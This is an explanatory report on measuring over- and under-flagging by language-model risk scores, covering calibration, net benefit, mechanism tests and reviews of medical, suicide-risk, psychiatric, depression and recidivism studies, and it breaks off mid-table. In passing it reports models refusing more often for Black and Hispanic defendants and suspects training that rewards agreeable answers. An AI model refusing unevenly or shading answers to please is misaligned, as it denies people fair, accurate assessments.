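The next table compares four ways of scoring the same 10,000 people, of whom 2% have the outcome. The first two use the classifier above and differ only in the scores they give its two groups. Everyone who scores above 5% gets a flag, and that threshold is appropriate if a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false flag.

| Scores given | AUC | Mean score | Calibration error | Brier score | People flagged | Net benefit |
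|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 8.4% or 0.25% | 0.85 | 2% | 0 | 0.0185 | 2,140 | 0.008 |
| Inflated: 82% or 11% | 0.85 | 26% | 0.24 | 0.143 | 10,000 | −0.032 |
| 2% for everyone | 0.50 | 2% | 0 | 0.0196 | 0 | 0 |
| 0% for everyone | 0.50 | 0% | 0.02 | 0.0200 | 0 | 0 |

The ratio of flagged people to actual cases is the simplest measure, but a high ratio does not prove over-flagging. With correct scores the ratio is 10.7, and every flag is warranted at this threshold. Van Calster and colleagues describe a real example, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of 894 women, 434 had cancer, and the model flagged 578 at the recommended threshold of 10%. Yet its scores were too low on average, with 23% more cancers than it predicted.

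Evaluators can better measure over-flagging by comparing the number of people a model flags with the number that calibrated scores would flag at the same threshold. In the table, the inflated scores flag 10,000 people and the correct ones 2,140, so 7,860 people are over-flagged.

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who get a flag, which is 20% here for the correct scores. It does not depend on the base rate, so it is easy to compare across studies but also easy to misread. In this case, 92% of the flags are false even though a rate of 20% sounds tolerable.

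Evaluators detect over-prediction by comparing the mean score with the observed rate. This comparison can miss errors that cancel out, as when a model overstates risk for half the population and understates it for the other half.

A calibration curve prevents this by plotting the observed rate against the score at each level of risk. It can also give a clue to the cause. Suppose that a model weights the base rate by α and the evidence by β, as in Grether's equation, and that everyone comes from one population. Rearranging the equation gives a straight line:

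true log odds = (1/β) × model's log odds + (1 − α/β) × log prior odds

Overreaction with β = 1.5 gives a slope of 0.67, while base-rate neglect alone shifts the line but leaves its slope at 1. These patterns are only suggestive evidence of either bias, because a wrong base rate also shifts the line and random noise in the scores also flattens it.

Expected calibration error, the average absolute gap between scores and observed rates, can be small even when a model greatly overstates the risk of a rare outcome. If everyone in a population has a 1% risk and a model scores them all at 4%, its calibration error is only 0.03, smaller than GPT-4o mini's best result in the census study. But the model overstates the risk fourfold, and a threshold of 3% would flag everyone, although only about 1% would have the outcome. The measure also ignores the direction of the gap, so it doesn't show whether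 a model over-predicts or under-predicts.

Wide bins can also hide errors in the scores. Suppose a model scores people with a 1% risk at 9% and an equal number with a 9% risk at 1%. If one bin covers all scores from 0 to 10%, its average score and its observed rate are both 5%, so the calibration error is zero. Bins with few people can show error when the scores are right. With 20 people per bin and a true risk of 10% for everyone, a model that correctly scores everyone at 10% would still have an average calibration error of about 0.05 by chance.

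The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 or 0. Van Calster and colleagues call it a proper measure, meaning that correct probabilities get the lowest Brier score on average. When the outcome is rare, however, even a poor model can get a Brier score near 0. In the table, correct probabilities get 0.0185 and a model that gives everyone 0% gets 0.0200. Dividing by the Brier score of the base-rate baseline makes differences easier to see. The model that scored a 1% risk at 4% has a Brier score of 0.0108, which is 9% worse than the baseline's 0.0099.

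Net benefit is the only measure in the table that accounts for the costs of the two mistakes. For a threshold t and n people, it is:

net benefit = true flags / n − (false flags / n) × t / (1 − t)

A model is worth using only if its net benefit is higher than that of flagging everybody and that of flagging nobody, which is always zero. The inflated scores rank people as well as the correct scores do, but they fail this test, and using them would be worse than having no model.

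Accuracy can mislead even when the outcome is common. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the tumour model, its probabilities improved but its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell. Recalibration raised the scores, which led to more false flags, and accuracy weights false flags and missed cancers equally. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit and the distribution of scores for people with and without the outcome.

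### Tests aimed at the mechanism

Population measures show that scores are too high, but not why. To find the cause, evaluators can change one part of a prompt at a time, as in the experiment proposed earlier for the teenager's case. Bayes' rule specifies how the score should change, even when nobody knows the correct starting score. The table applies four such tests to the teenager with overlapping indicators, whose correct score is 35%.

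| Change to the prompt | What Bayes' rule requires | Correct score |
|---|---|---|
| State a base rate of 2.9% instead of 15.1% | Odds fall to about a sixth, as the prior odds do | 8% |
| Add an indicator with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, given the others | Odds rise 1.8 times | 49% |
| Add an irrelevant fact | No change | 35% |
| Reverse the order of the facts | No change | 35% |

**Changing the base rate.** In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models problems that stated every number, with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. If a model weights the base rate correctly, plotting its log odds against the log odds of the base rate gives a slope of 1. The slope was close to 1 for all six configurations, which included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the small Qwen3 8B. Jhang notes that this alone does not show that the models' answers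 are correct, because a model that doubled every likelihood ratio would also have a slope of 1. However, the errors in the final probabilities were also small.

Small models did worse when the problems were written as stories. In Jhang's pilot, which had only four problems per condition, GPT-4o mini missed the correct probability on story problems by an average of 11 percentage points. Qwen3 8B, run through a different service, missed by 30. Jhang's later experiments also counted how often an answer repeated a percentage from the story, which helps detect models that confuse sensitivity with PPV.

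Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that models can also give a stated base rate too much weight. Six open base models and their tuned versions judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock told them that 20% of the texts were by AI, and then that 80% were. The odds of answering "AI" should have risen 16-fold. On the log scale, the base models' odds moved only 6% to 51% as far as they should have, while the odds for five of the six tuned models moved 1.3 to 3.9 times as far as they should have. For the tuned Gemma 3 4B, the odds rose about 42,000-fold.

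This does not contradict the neglect that Li and Rui found with stereotyped descriptions. Laubrock used answer-word scores, which tuning generally makes more extreme, and the tuned models' answers also varied more from text to text. Changing the wording to name the human share first roughly halved Gemma's shift on the log scale. An evaluator should therefore try several phrasings and compare the model's response to the base rate with its response to the evidence.

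When evaluators add or remove an indicator, they should compare odds rather than percentage points, since the same indicator adds fewer points when the outcome is rare. Because indicators overlap, estimating the right odds ratio takes data on real people.

Another check needs no data. If the omission of the boy's grades is no evidence of what they are, his score without them must lie between his scores with poor grades and with good ones. A model that gives 30% with no grades mentioned, 60% with poor grades and 35% with good grades is inconsistent. How evaluators remove a fact may matter, so *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) compares deleting a fact with replacing it with a note that it is "not specified".

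Evaluators can't replace these tests by asking the model which facts influenced it. AlMarri and colleagues asked four models whether each feature would raise the prediction, lower it or make no difference. The answers matched the features' measured effects only 25% to 57% of the time on average, when guessing would give 33%.

Feng and colleagues inserted either a repeated piece of evidence or clinically irrelevant text into medical cases. Neither adds information, but the model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, depending on the model. Some of that could be ordinary variation between runs, so a test like this should also run the unchanged prompt more than once. Repeating a fact is a good test by itself, because a model that raises its score in response is counting the same evidence twice.

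Feng and colleagues also reordered the evidence in 1,050 cases that they revealed to nine models one fact at a time. The final outcome changed in 29% to 53% of comparisons. This overstates the effect of order alone, because each model could answer at any point and might have seen different facts in the two orders before answering. Once both versions had presented sufficient evidence, the models' probabilities were similar. For a risk score, a cleaner test is to present all the facts at once in both orders. The facts must also have no natural sequence, since low mood that began before a boy's grades fell may mean something different from low mood that followed.

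*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) examined model ratings of how urgently patients need care. Shuffling the order of the evidence changed every model's agreement with the reference ratings. Removing later parts of the evidence made almost no difference, but removing the patient's main complaint did. Using both shuffling and removal can therefore show which facts a model relies on.

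### When there are few positive cases

A random sample of 1,000 people contains about 20 cases if the base rate is 2%. If a model flags 18 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Wadekar and Reiter had the same problem with a survey of 9,205 people, 411 of whom had attempted suicide. Their classifier's estimated sensitivity had a standard error of 6 percentage points, compared with 1 point for specificity. Running the model ten times on each person reduces the noise in its answers, but not the uncertainty that comes from having few cases.

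Evaluators can collect extra cases to measure sensitivity, then use the formula above to calculate PPV at the real base rate. They still need many people without the outcome to measure specificity precisely, because a small change in specificity changes PPV a lot when cases are rare. With a base rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 99% gives a PPV of 65%, while 98% gives only 48%.

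### Subgroups and an unavoidable trade-off

An average can hide opposite errors in different groups. If 10% of boys and 10% of girls use drugs, and a model scores boys at 15% and girls at 5%, the mean score across equal numbers of boys and girls is still correct. McKinney and colleagues recommend deciding in advance to report results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Each group needs enough positive cases and labels of similar quality. Otherwise, group differences in policing or in honesty about drug use may look like differences in the model's accuracy.

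Even with perfect labels, a model can't generally satisfy every reasonable standard of equal treatment. Pollanen cites proofs by Alexandra Chouldechova and by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that calibration and equal error rates conflict when groups have different base rates. A short version of the argument uses average scores. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y that of people without it, and suppose both are the same in every group. If scores are calibrated, a group's mean score must equal its base rate p:

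p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

This can hold at two different base rates only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means the model must predict perfectly.

A tool's flags can be equally likely to be correct in two groups even though it wrongly flags a larger share of people in one of them. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 60% and a PPV of 50% in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 10% and 30%. In the first group, it makes 60 true flags and 60 false ones, so it wrongly flags 6.7% of the 900 people without the outcome. In the second, it makes 180 of each, so it wrongly flags 25.7% of the 700 people without the outcome. Someone without the outcome is therefore almost four times as likely to be flagged in the second group.

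An evaluator could equalise the false positive rates by raising the threshold for the group with the higher rate, but the tool would then miss more of that group's true cases. A gap in false positive rates does not by itself show that scores are miscalibrated for either group. In the COMPAS data, among defendants who did not reoffend violently, the tool flagged 14.2% of Black defendants and 4.9% of white defendants. To find out whether the tool overstated the risk for Black defendants, an evaluator would have to compare scores with outcomes within each group, using a record of violence that did not depend on where police looked for crime.

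## Risk judgements in medicine and mental health

For some diseases, published studies show how common the disease is among patients with certain symptoms and how much a test result should change that probability. Researchers can then check a model's estimates against these figures. Psychiatry has few such figures, so most studies there compare models with clinicians, questionnaires or structured interviews. Models flag too many patients in some of these studies and too few in others, sometimes when assessing the same patients.

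### Disease probabilities before and after a test

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants about common situations in primary care. In one, a 35-year-old smoker has had a cough, a fever and worsening shortness of breath for five days. The practitioners estimated her probability of pneumonia from this description, then estimated it again as if a chest X-ray had come back positive, and as if it had come back negative. A panel of physicians set reference ranges using systematic reviews and other published evidence.

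Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, gave GPT-4 the same cases, 100 times each. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, repeated the experiment with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from September 2024. The table gives the median answers and the likelihood ratio each group in effect applied to a positive test. The models' ratios are approximate because they are calculated from the median answers.

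| Case | Reference | Practitioners | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before X-ray | 25–42% | 80% | 72% | 70% |
| Pneumonia, after positive X-ray | 46–65% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Likelihood ratio applied | 2.6 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Breast cancer, before mammogram | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Breast cancer, after positive mammogram | 3–9% | 50% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| Likelihood ratio applied | 13–33 | 44 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
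| Cardiac ischemia, before stress test | 1–4.4% | 10% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Cardiac ischemia, after positive stress test | 2–11% | 70% | 69% | 11% |
| Likelihood ratio applied | 2.0–2.7 | 21 | 86 | 2.3 |

For cardiac ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart, GPT-4's initial estimate was within the reference range, but the model then overreacted enormously to the stress test. Its estimate for pneumonia was about twice as high as it should have been even before any test.

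Some of GPT-4's errors offset each other. It also overreacted to a negative X-ray, lowering its estimate from 72% to 25%, when the correct likelihood ratio would have lowered it only to 46%. The overreaction brought its answer closer to the reference range of 10 to 19%. For breast cancer, its initial estimate was about five times too high, but it gave the mammogram too little weight, so its final answer fell within the reference range and checking that answer alone would have revealed neither error.

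The fourth case shows how misunderstanding the outcome can inflate a risk estimate. A 65-year-old man has foul-smelling urine but no pain, which suggests harmless bacteria rather than an infection. Even after a positive urine culture, his probability of a urinary tract infection is at most 8.3%. Both models gave a median estimate of 90%, and practitioners gave a median of 80%. Rodman and colleagues think GPT-4 accepted the question's suggestion that he had an infection, while some practitioners recognised that the suggestion was wrong.

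GPT-4's average error was smaller than the practitioners' in every case before testing and after a negative result, partly because its answers varied less. For the urinary infection before testing, its median estimate (26%) was further from the truth than theirs (20%), but its average error was 26 percentage points and theirs was 32. A fifth question stated that a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and that a test for it has 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. GPT-4 correctly answered that a positive result means a 2% chance of disease, while the practitioners' median answer was 95%.

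The newer model, o1-preview, corrected the error on the stress test but not the one on pneumonia, although it was much better at naming diseases. On 70 difficult published cases, it suggested the right diagnosis or a very close one 89% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4. A model can therefore get better at identifying diseases without getting better at estimating how probable they are. Both models are now old, and four cases are too few to show how well current models estimate disease probabilities.

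### Suicide risk

Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, studied krisenchat, a German crisis chat service for people up to age 25. Four of its counsellors scored 100 chat histories of girls and young women on a 16-item checklist of suicide risk factors, such as hopelessness, a recent loss or a suicide plan. The total score places a person in one of four risk levels, and the researchers selected 25 histories from each. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from late 2023, completed the same checklist, with or without worked examples in the prompt. The table shows the approximate distribution of its ratings, calculated from the sensitivity and specificity at each level.

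| Risk level | Counsellors | Mixtral, no examples | Mixtral, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25 | 59 | 18 |
| Moderate | 25 | 33 | 35 |
| High | 25 | 6 | 34 |
| Very high | 25 | 1 | 13 |

Without examples, the model flagged far too few cases. Its sensitivity was 5% for the high level and 6% for the very high level, with specificities of 93% and 100%. Examples raised the sensitivities to 48% and 31% and lowered the specificities to 70% and 92%.

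The checklist fixed how many points each fact was worth, so the model must have made these errors by overlooking or misjudging facts, not by weighting them wrongly. Without examples, it detected only 4% of suicide plans. In another version of the test, it noted that a user had confirmed having a plan but still concluded that she had expressed no current suicidal thoughts. The software also gave the model only the excerpts selected as most relevant from each history. Users at the very high risk level had written a median of 370 messages, compared with 74 at the low level, so the model may never have seen some of the most important messages.

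OpenAI's models did much better on easier material. In Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, five clinicians rated 125 invented journal entries as showing no, low, moderate or high risk. They rated 50 as moderate or high, which the researchers counted as calling for intervention. The consensus of five models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, flagged 54, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 91%. GPT-3.5 Turbo alone had a specificity of only 47%, so it wrongly flagged about 40 of the 75 entries the clinicians had rated as no or low risk.

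The combined models also overrated the risk in some of the safest entries. They rated 31 as "no risk" and 40 as "low risk", while the clinicians rated 55 and 20 that way. This doesn't affect the intervention figures, since neither category called for intervention. The test also favoured the models, because GPT-4o mini had written the entries and an unusually large share called for intervention. If only 2% of real entries called for intervention, 18% of flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity, instead of 87%.

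In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 180 adults who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm, partner violence, or substance misuse, and asked each to rate the greatest risk they had faced. The researchers turned the answers into case descriptions for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2024. GPT-4 gave the same severity rating as the participant in 80% of the suicide and self-harm cases, 88% of the partner-violence cases and 83% of the substance-misuse cases. Claude's figures were 78%, 86% and 79%.

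Both models identified the type of risk in every description. But every description contained a real risk, so the study can't measure how often the models flag a risk that isn't there. The agreement percentages also don't show whether the ratings that disagreed were too high or too low.

*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026), a review of 11 studies, gives the clearest report of errors in both directions. In one study, Lauderdale and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini with mental health professionals on cases of military veterans. The models overrated the least acute cases and underrated the most acute. In another, GPT-4's estimates of the probability of a suicide attempt were similar to those of professionals, but it overestimated suicidal thoughts and mental pain. Elbarbary and colleagues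 still conclude that the evidence shows systematic underestimation, which doesn't fit these results.

Random mistakes alone could produce the pattern seen with the veterans, because on a bounded scale the least acute case can only be rated too high and the most acute case only too low. The crisis chats give better evidence of a real tendency to rate people towards the middle, which is the opposite of overconfidence. With examples in the prompt, Mixtral placed about 31 of 100 people in the two extreme levels, while the counsellors placed 50 there.

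Although the models underrated acute cases, GPT-4o recommended hospitalisation for every veteran, regardless of how acute the case was. A model can therefore underrate the risk to the people in most danger and still treat too many people as high-risk when it recommends a response.

### What agreement with clinicians leaves open

Most of these suicide studies treat clinicians' ratings as correct, and the pneumonia case shows why that is risky. GPT-4's answer of 72% looks slightly low next to the practitioners' 80%, but it is about twice what the published evidence supports. Morgan and colleagues found that practitioners generally overestimated the probability of disease by a factor of 2 to 10.

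None of the suicide studies described here checked ratings against later suicide attempts. Elbarbary and colleagues cite earlier research in which predictions from traditional risk factors were only slightly better than chance. If a model rates someone's risk lower than a clinician does, either rating could be more accurate. Agreement on plain facts is still informative, because a model that overlooks a user's statement that she has a suicide plan has made an error, whatever happens to her later.

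Clinicians also disagree with one another, which limits how well any model can match them. Among the five clinicians who read the journal entries, exact agreement on the level of risk was only 56%.

### Psychiatric diagnosis

Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns vs. Patients*, asked 16 models and six experienced psychiatrists and psychotherapists to diagnose seven people from long interviews about their lives. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three of the seven had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods, relationships and self-image. Three had narcissistic personality disorder, and one was healthy. Four other clinicians had confirmed each patient's diagnosis. Each model assessed every interview three times.

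| | Models | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline, sensitivity | 98% | 67% |
| Borderline, PPV | 73% | 100% |
| Narcissistic, sensitivity | 3.5% | 33% |
| Narcissistic, PPV | 100% | 100% |

The models over-diagnosed borderline disorder and almost never diagnosed narcissistic disorder. They also diagnosed avoidant personality disorder 54 times in 336 attempts, although nobody in the sample had it. GPT-4o, by contrast, wrongly classified patients as healthy in 10 of 18 attempts. On a confidence scale from 1 to 4, the models averaged 2.9 and the clinicians 2.5. Clinicians labelled 19% of their diagnoses as guesses, while the models labelled none that way.

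The clinicians got 51% of the diagnoses right on average, while most of the models got 57%. The clinicians agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance.

Drożdż and colleagues suspect that models avoid the word "narcissistic" because it is an everyday insult and training rewards agreeable answers. As evidence, they note that the models correctly rated the severity of the narcissistic patients' problems more often than the clinicians did (41% against 22%). But a model can recognise that someone has severe problems without recognising which disorder causes them.

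Base rates could also explain the result. Nobody told the models that three of the seven people had narcissistic disorder. If clinicians diagnose it much less often than borderline disorder in ordinary practice, a model that used realistic base rates would favour borderline and look biased on this sample. With only three patients per disorder, quirks of individual interviews could also have affected the result.

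*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample, 555 adults. Participants talked about stressful experiences without being asked directly about symptoms, and separately completed a structured diagnostic interview. Five models read the transcripts and answered yes or no for each disorder. The table compares their accuracy with that of answering "no" for everyone.

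| Disorder | Share who had it | Always "no" | Least accurate model | Most accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder | 27% | 73% | 49% (GPT-4o mini) | 72% (GPT-4.1 mini) |
| Depression | 15% | 85% | 77% (GPT-4o mini) | 86% (GPT-4.1 mini) |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 23% | 77% | 65% (Llama 3) | 81% (GPT-4.1 mini) |

GPT-4o mini must have over-flagged anxiety. It was wrong about 51% of the participants, but only 27% had an anxiety disorder. Even if it missed all of them, it wrongly flagged at least 24% of the participants, or about a third of those without the disorder.

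Zhu and colleagues focused on the opposite error, missed cases, using the short explanations that GPT-4.1 mini wrote before each answer. They counted words for symptoms, disrupted daily life, and protective facts such as coping well or having supportive friends. The explanations contained more protective words when the model missed an anxiety disorder than when it detected one (1.28 against 0.74 on average). Explanations of missed anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder cases also contained more symptom words. For depression, the clearest difference was that explanations of missed cases seldom mentioned disrupted daily life. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model often identified symptoms but discounted them when the person seemed to be coping.

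### Could one tendency cause both errors?

A model that gives too much weight to whatever stands out could over-diagnose one patient because of their stormy relationships and miss a diagnosis in another because of their steady job. Overreacting equally to all the evidence could add false diagnoses but not cause missed ones, because it pushes every score away from the base rate. If the base rate is 23% and the model answers "yes" above 50%, anyone who should get a "yes" already has a score above the base rate, and overreaction raises it further.

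The extra weight can cause both errors only if it falls on particular facts. The next table shows two hypothetical people from a population in which 22.5% have post-traumatic stress disorder. Giving a fact double weight means squaring its likelihood ratio.

| Evidence | Correct score | Fact given double weight | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms (likelihood ratio 2.5) | 42% | Symptoms | 64% |
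| Symptoms (10), good support and steady work (0.5) | 59% | Support and work | 42% |

At a 50% threshold, the model wrongly flags the first person and misses the second. But if we choose the salient fact only after seeing the error, this explanation could fit almost any result. In the second row, for example, also doubling the weight of the symptoms would have produced a confident "yes".

The data do not establish that this happened. Drożdż and colleagues did not measure how much each fact affected a diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues analysed explanations, which, as they acknowledge, may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Their counts of symptom words may also include symptoms the model said were absent. In one explanation for a "no", the model wrote that there were no clear reports of low mood or hopelessness, but a simple word count would treat both terms as evidence of symptoms.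 That could explain the surprising finding that missed cases had more symptom words.

Researchers could remove the passages about work and friends from a transcript, and separately those about symptoms, to test whether the model's estimated odds change more than the diagnostic data justify.

### When the rater matters more than the patient

The direction of the error can change even when the patients stay the same. *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* (Lho, Park and colleagues, 2025) used sentences that 1,064 Korean psychiatric patients had completed about themselves. According to self-report questionnaires, 810 of the patients had at least moderate depression. The error rates in the table are calculated from the study's accuracy and AUC figures, which is possible because the AUC of a yes-or-no label is the average of its sensitivity and specificity.

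| Model and prompt | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 90% | 54% | about 850 |
| GPT-4o, four examples | 74% | 77% | about 650 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 63% | 83% | about 550 |
| GPT-3.5, four examples | 85% | 55% | about 800 |

Without examples, GPT-4o flagged slightly too many patients, and GPT-3.5 missed more than a third of the depressed patients. Adding examples made GPT-4o flag fewer patients and GPT-3.5 flag more.

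Lin (2026) studied such differences systematically in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*. He combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring methods to create 880 "raters". Each rated 189 interviews on the eight symptoms of a standard depression questionnaire, which the participants had also completed. A total score of 10 or more out of 24 counts as a positive screen, and 30% of the participants screened positive.

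The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variance in depression ratings, while consistent differences between participants accounted for only 10.5%. Counting every effect that involved the participant, such as one model rating a particular person unusually high, raises the participants' share to 31%. If the ratings mainly measured depression, that share would be more than half. In a repeat of the analysis with 86 new interviews, the choice of model accounted for 26.2% and consistent differences between participants for 13.0%.

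Even models with good discrimination could flag far too many people. In typical configurations, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had almost the same AUC, 0.81 and 0.80. Out of 100 people, 30 of whom screen positive on the questionnaire, Qwen would flag 24, 8 of them falsely, and miss 14 of the 30. Mistral would flag 80, 51 of them falsely, and miss only one.

Small changes to the prompt also affected how many people the models flagged. Some versions used the letters A to D for how often a symptom occurred. Reversing their order, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points. Telling models to count only symptoms that the person had explicitly reported lowered the median share flagged by 27 points.

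Most of the disagreement was about how many people to flag, but some was about which people. Two randomly chosen raters with AUCs of at least 0.70 disagreed on 40% of participants. When Lin made such raters flag equal numbers of people, they still disagreed on 18%. Resetting the thresholds using questionnaire results from 40 participants reduced the overall disagreement almost as much, to about 20%.

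Lin also found that raters flagged talkative participants more often than their questionnaire scores predicted. The models may have treated the amount of speech as a sign of depression, or people who spoke more may have mentioned more problems. Among people below the screening threshold, raters were also more likely to flag those with more trauma symptoms, which suggests that the ratings partly reflected distress in general.

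The models were fairly small, with at most 21 billion parameters, and they answered without writing out their reasoning. The larger ones ranked participants better but were not better calibrated. Lin did not test frontier models, which might be more consistent. He also had no clinicians rate the transcripts, so we can't tell whether two psychiatrists would have disagreed less than the models did. They might not have, since in a 1971 study that Lin cites, American and British psychiatrists disagreed after watching the same videotaped interviews.

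## Predictions checked against recorded outcomes

Arrest records and survey answers contain errors, but they don't depend on a clinician's opinion of the person, so evaluators can use them to count a model's mistakes. Tests on reoffending, drug use and other recorded outcomes have found both false flags and missed cases.

### Reoffending in Broward County

Tan, Mallari and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Generative Models to Humans in High-Stakes Decision-Making?*, compared four language models with people and with COMPAS. The study used 1,000 defendants from the Broward County data, 47.6% of whom had a new arrest within two years. Each model received a defendant's sex, age, current charge and criminal record, then predicted, yes or no, whether the person would commit another crime within two years.

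Each human answer is the majority vote of 20 online workers who answered the same question in an earlier study. For COMPAS, a score of 5 or more out of 10 counts as a "yes". The language models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

| | Share flagged | Accuracy | Wrongly flagged, of those not rearrested | Missed, of those rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
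| COMPAS | 45.8% | 65.2% | 31.5% | 38.4% |
| People | 48.4% | 67.0% | 32.3% | 33.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.2% | 64.0% | 37.8% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.1% | 63.0% | 47.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 59.7% | 63.5% | 46.4% | 25.6% |
| Mistral NeMo | 61.7% | 62.2% | 50.0% | 24.4% |

Three of the four models flagged about 60% of the defendants. GPT-4o correctly flagged 39 more defendants than the workers did, and wrongly flagged 79 more. If "yes" means "more likely than not", GPT-4o flagged too many people. The extra flags would be worthwhile only if missing a reoffender were at least twice as bad as a false flag. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four, flagged a share of defendants closest to the actual reoffending rate.

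A "yes" from GPT-4o was also weak evidence. It was only 1.6 times as common among people who were rearrested as among those who were not. That likelihood ratio is lower than the workers' 2.0 and the 1.8 assumed for each of the teenager's indicators.

The models agreed with the workers on 82% to 88% of defendants, but with COMPAS on only 64% to 66%. They seem to have judged the facts much as people do, but to have answered "yes" on less evidence. GPT-4o and COMPAS were almost equally accurate, yet they disagreed about roughly one defendant in three, so the choice of tool would often have decided the label. Equally accurate tools can agree more often than this. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) fitted many similarly accurate models to prison records from Catalonia and found much more agreement than the theoretical minimum,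 though all their models were variants of one simple scoring formula.

COMPAS's errors differed by race. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) quotes figures that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS gave a higher-risk rating to 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it gave a lower-risk rating to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white ones.

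When the prompt stated the defendant's race, the share of people flagged fell by about 1 to 4.5 percentage points for all four language models. The models refused to answer more often for Black and Hispanic defendants than for white ones. When Tan and colleagues added the workers' votes and the COMPAS score to the prompt, accuracy rose and the share flagged fell below the true rate in all three groups. With this help, the models were more accurate than people for white and Hispanic defendants, but not for Black defendants.

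### Later tests on rearrest and parole

Chun, Elkins and Lee (2026), in *AgenticSimLaw*, asked models whether young adult offenders in a US survey would be rearrested within three years. Each description listed 27 facts about the person's schooling, work, family, drug use and criminal history. About 28% of the people had been rearrested. The table shows the accuracy of four commercial models, each tested on 150 cases with three prompts.

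| Model | Immediate answer | Reasoning first | Reasoning, with 30 solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 71% | 47% |
| o3-mini | 49% | 53% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 34% | 71% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 53% | 57% |

Answering "no" for everyone would have been 71% accurate. Compared with that baseline, each true flag raises accuracy and each false flag lowers it by the same amount. Claude 3.5 Haiku's immediate answers were 37 percentage points less accurate than the baseline, so they included 37 more false flags than true ones for every 100 people. When the prompt asked the same model to reason first about the same people, it answered "no" every time.

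This calculation assumes that Chun and colleagues did not count unusable replies as errors. They also report F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and PPV. The accuracies are safer evidence because several of the F1 scores are arithmetically impossible at this base rate if they describe the rearrested group.

Answering "no" for everyone was close to the best available set of yes-or-no answers, though it is useless for ranking people and Chun and colleagues treat it as a failure. The most accurate conventional model was right 76% of the time. The highest AUC among the conventional models was only 0.66, so few people can have warranted a score above 50%.

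Small open models mostly avoided the commercial models' error. With the immediate-answer prompt, Dolphin 3 was 77% accurate and flagged more people correctly than incorrectly. Chun and colleagues also had small models argue each case as prosecutor and defence before a third gave a verdict. The best accuracy was 76%, and the models' stated confidence did not correlate with whether they were right.

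Two other 2026 studies suggest that the kind of information also matters. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports that, in one sentencing dataset, a language model's predictions of reoffending added nothing to the recorded facts about the defendants. None of those facts strongly predicted reoffending either.

Laqueur and Copus (2026), in *Computational Clinical Judgment*, gave seven language models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings. GPT-5 predicted rearrest better than a statistical model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables. The transcripts may contain details missing from the administrative variables, so GPT-5's advantage could come from better information, better use of it, or both. The sample was small, and GPT-5's stated reasons did not reliably explain its predictions.

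### Drug use in two national surveys

The youth drug-use study by Li and colleagues found the opposite error. It used the 2023 rounds of the Youth Risk Behavior Survey and the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, limited to people aged 15 to 25. About 35% of the first sample and 33% of the second counted as users of illicit drugs. The study gave Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, each person's answers to other survey questions and had it predict whether that person used drugs.

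| Method | Youth Risk Behavior Survey: accuracy | AUC | National Survey on Drug Use and Health: accuracy | AUC |
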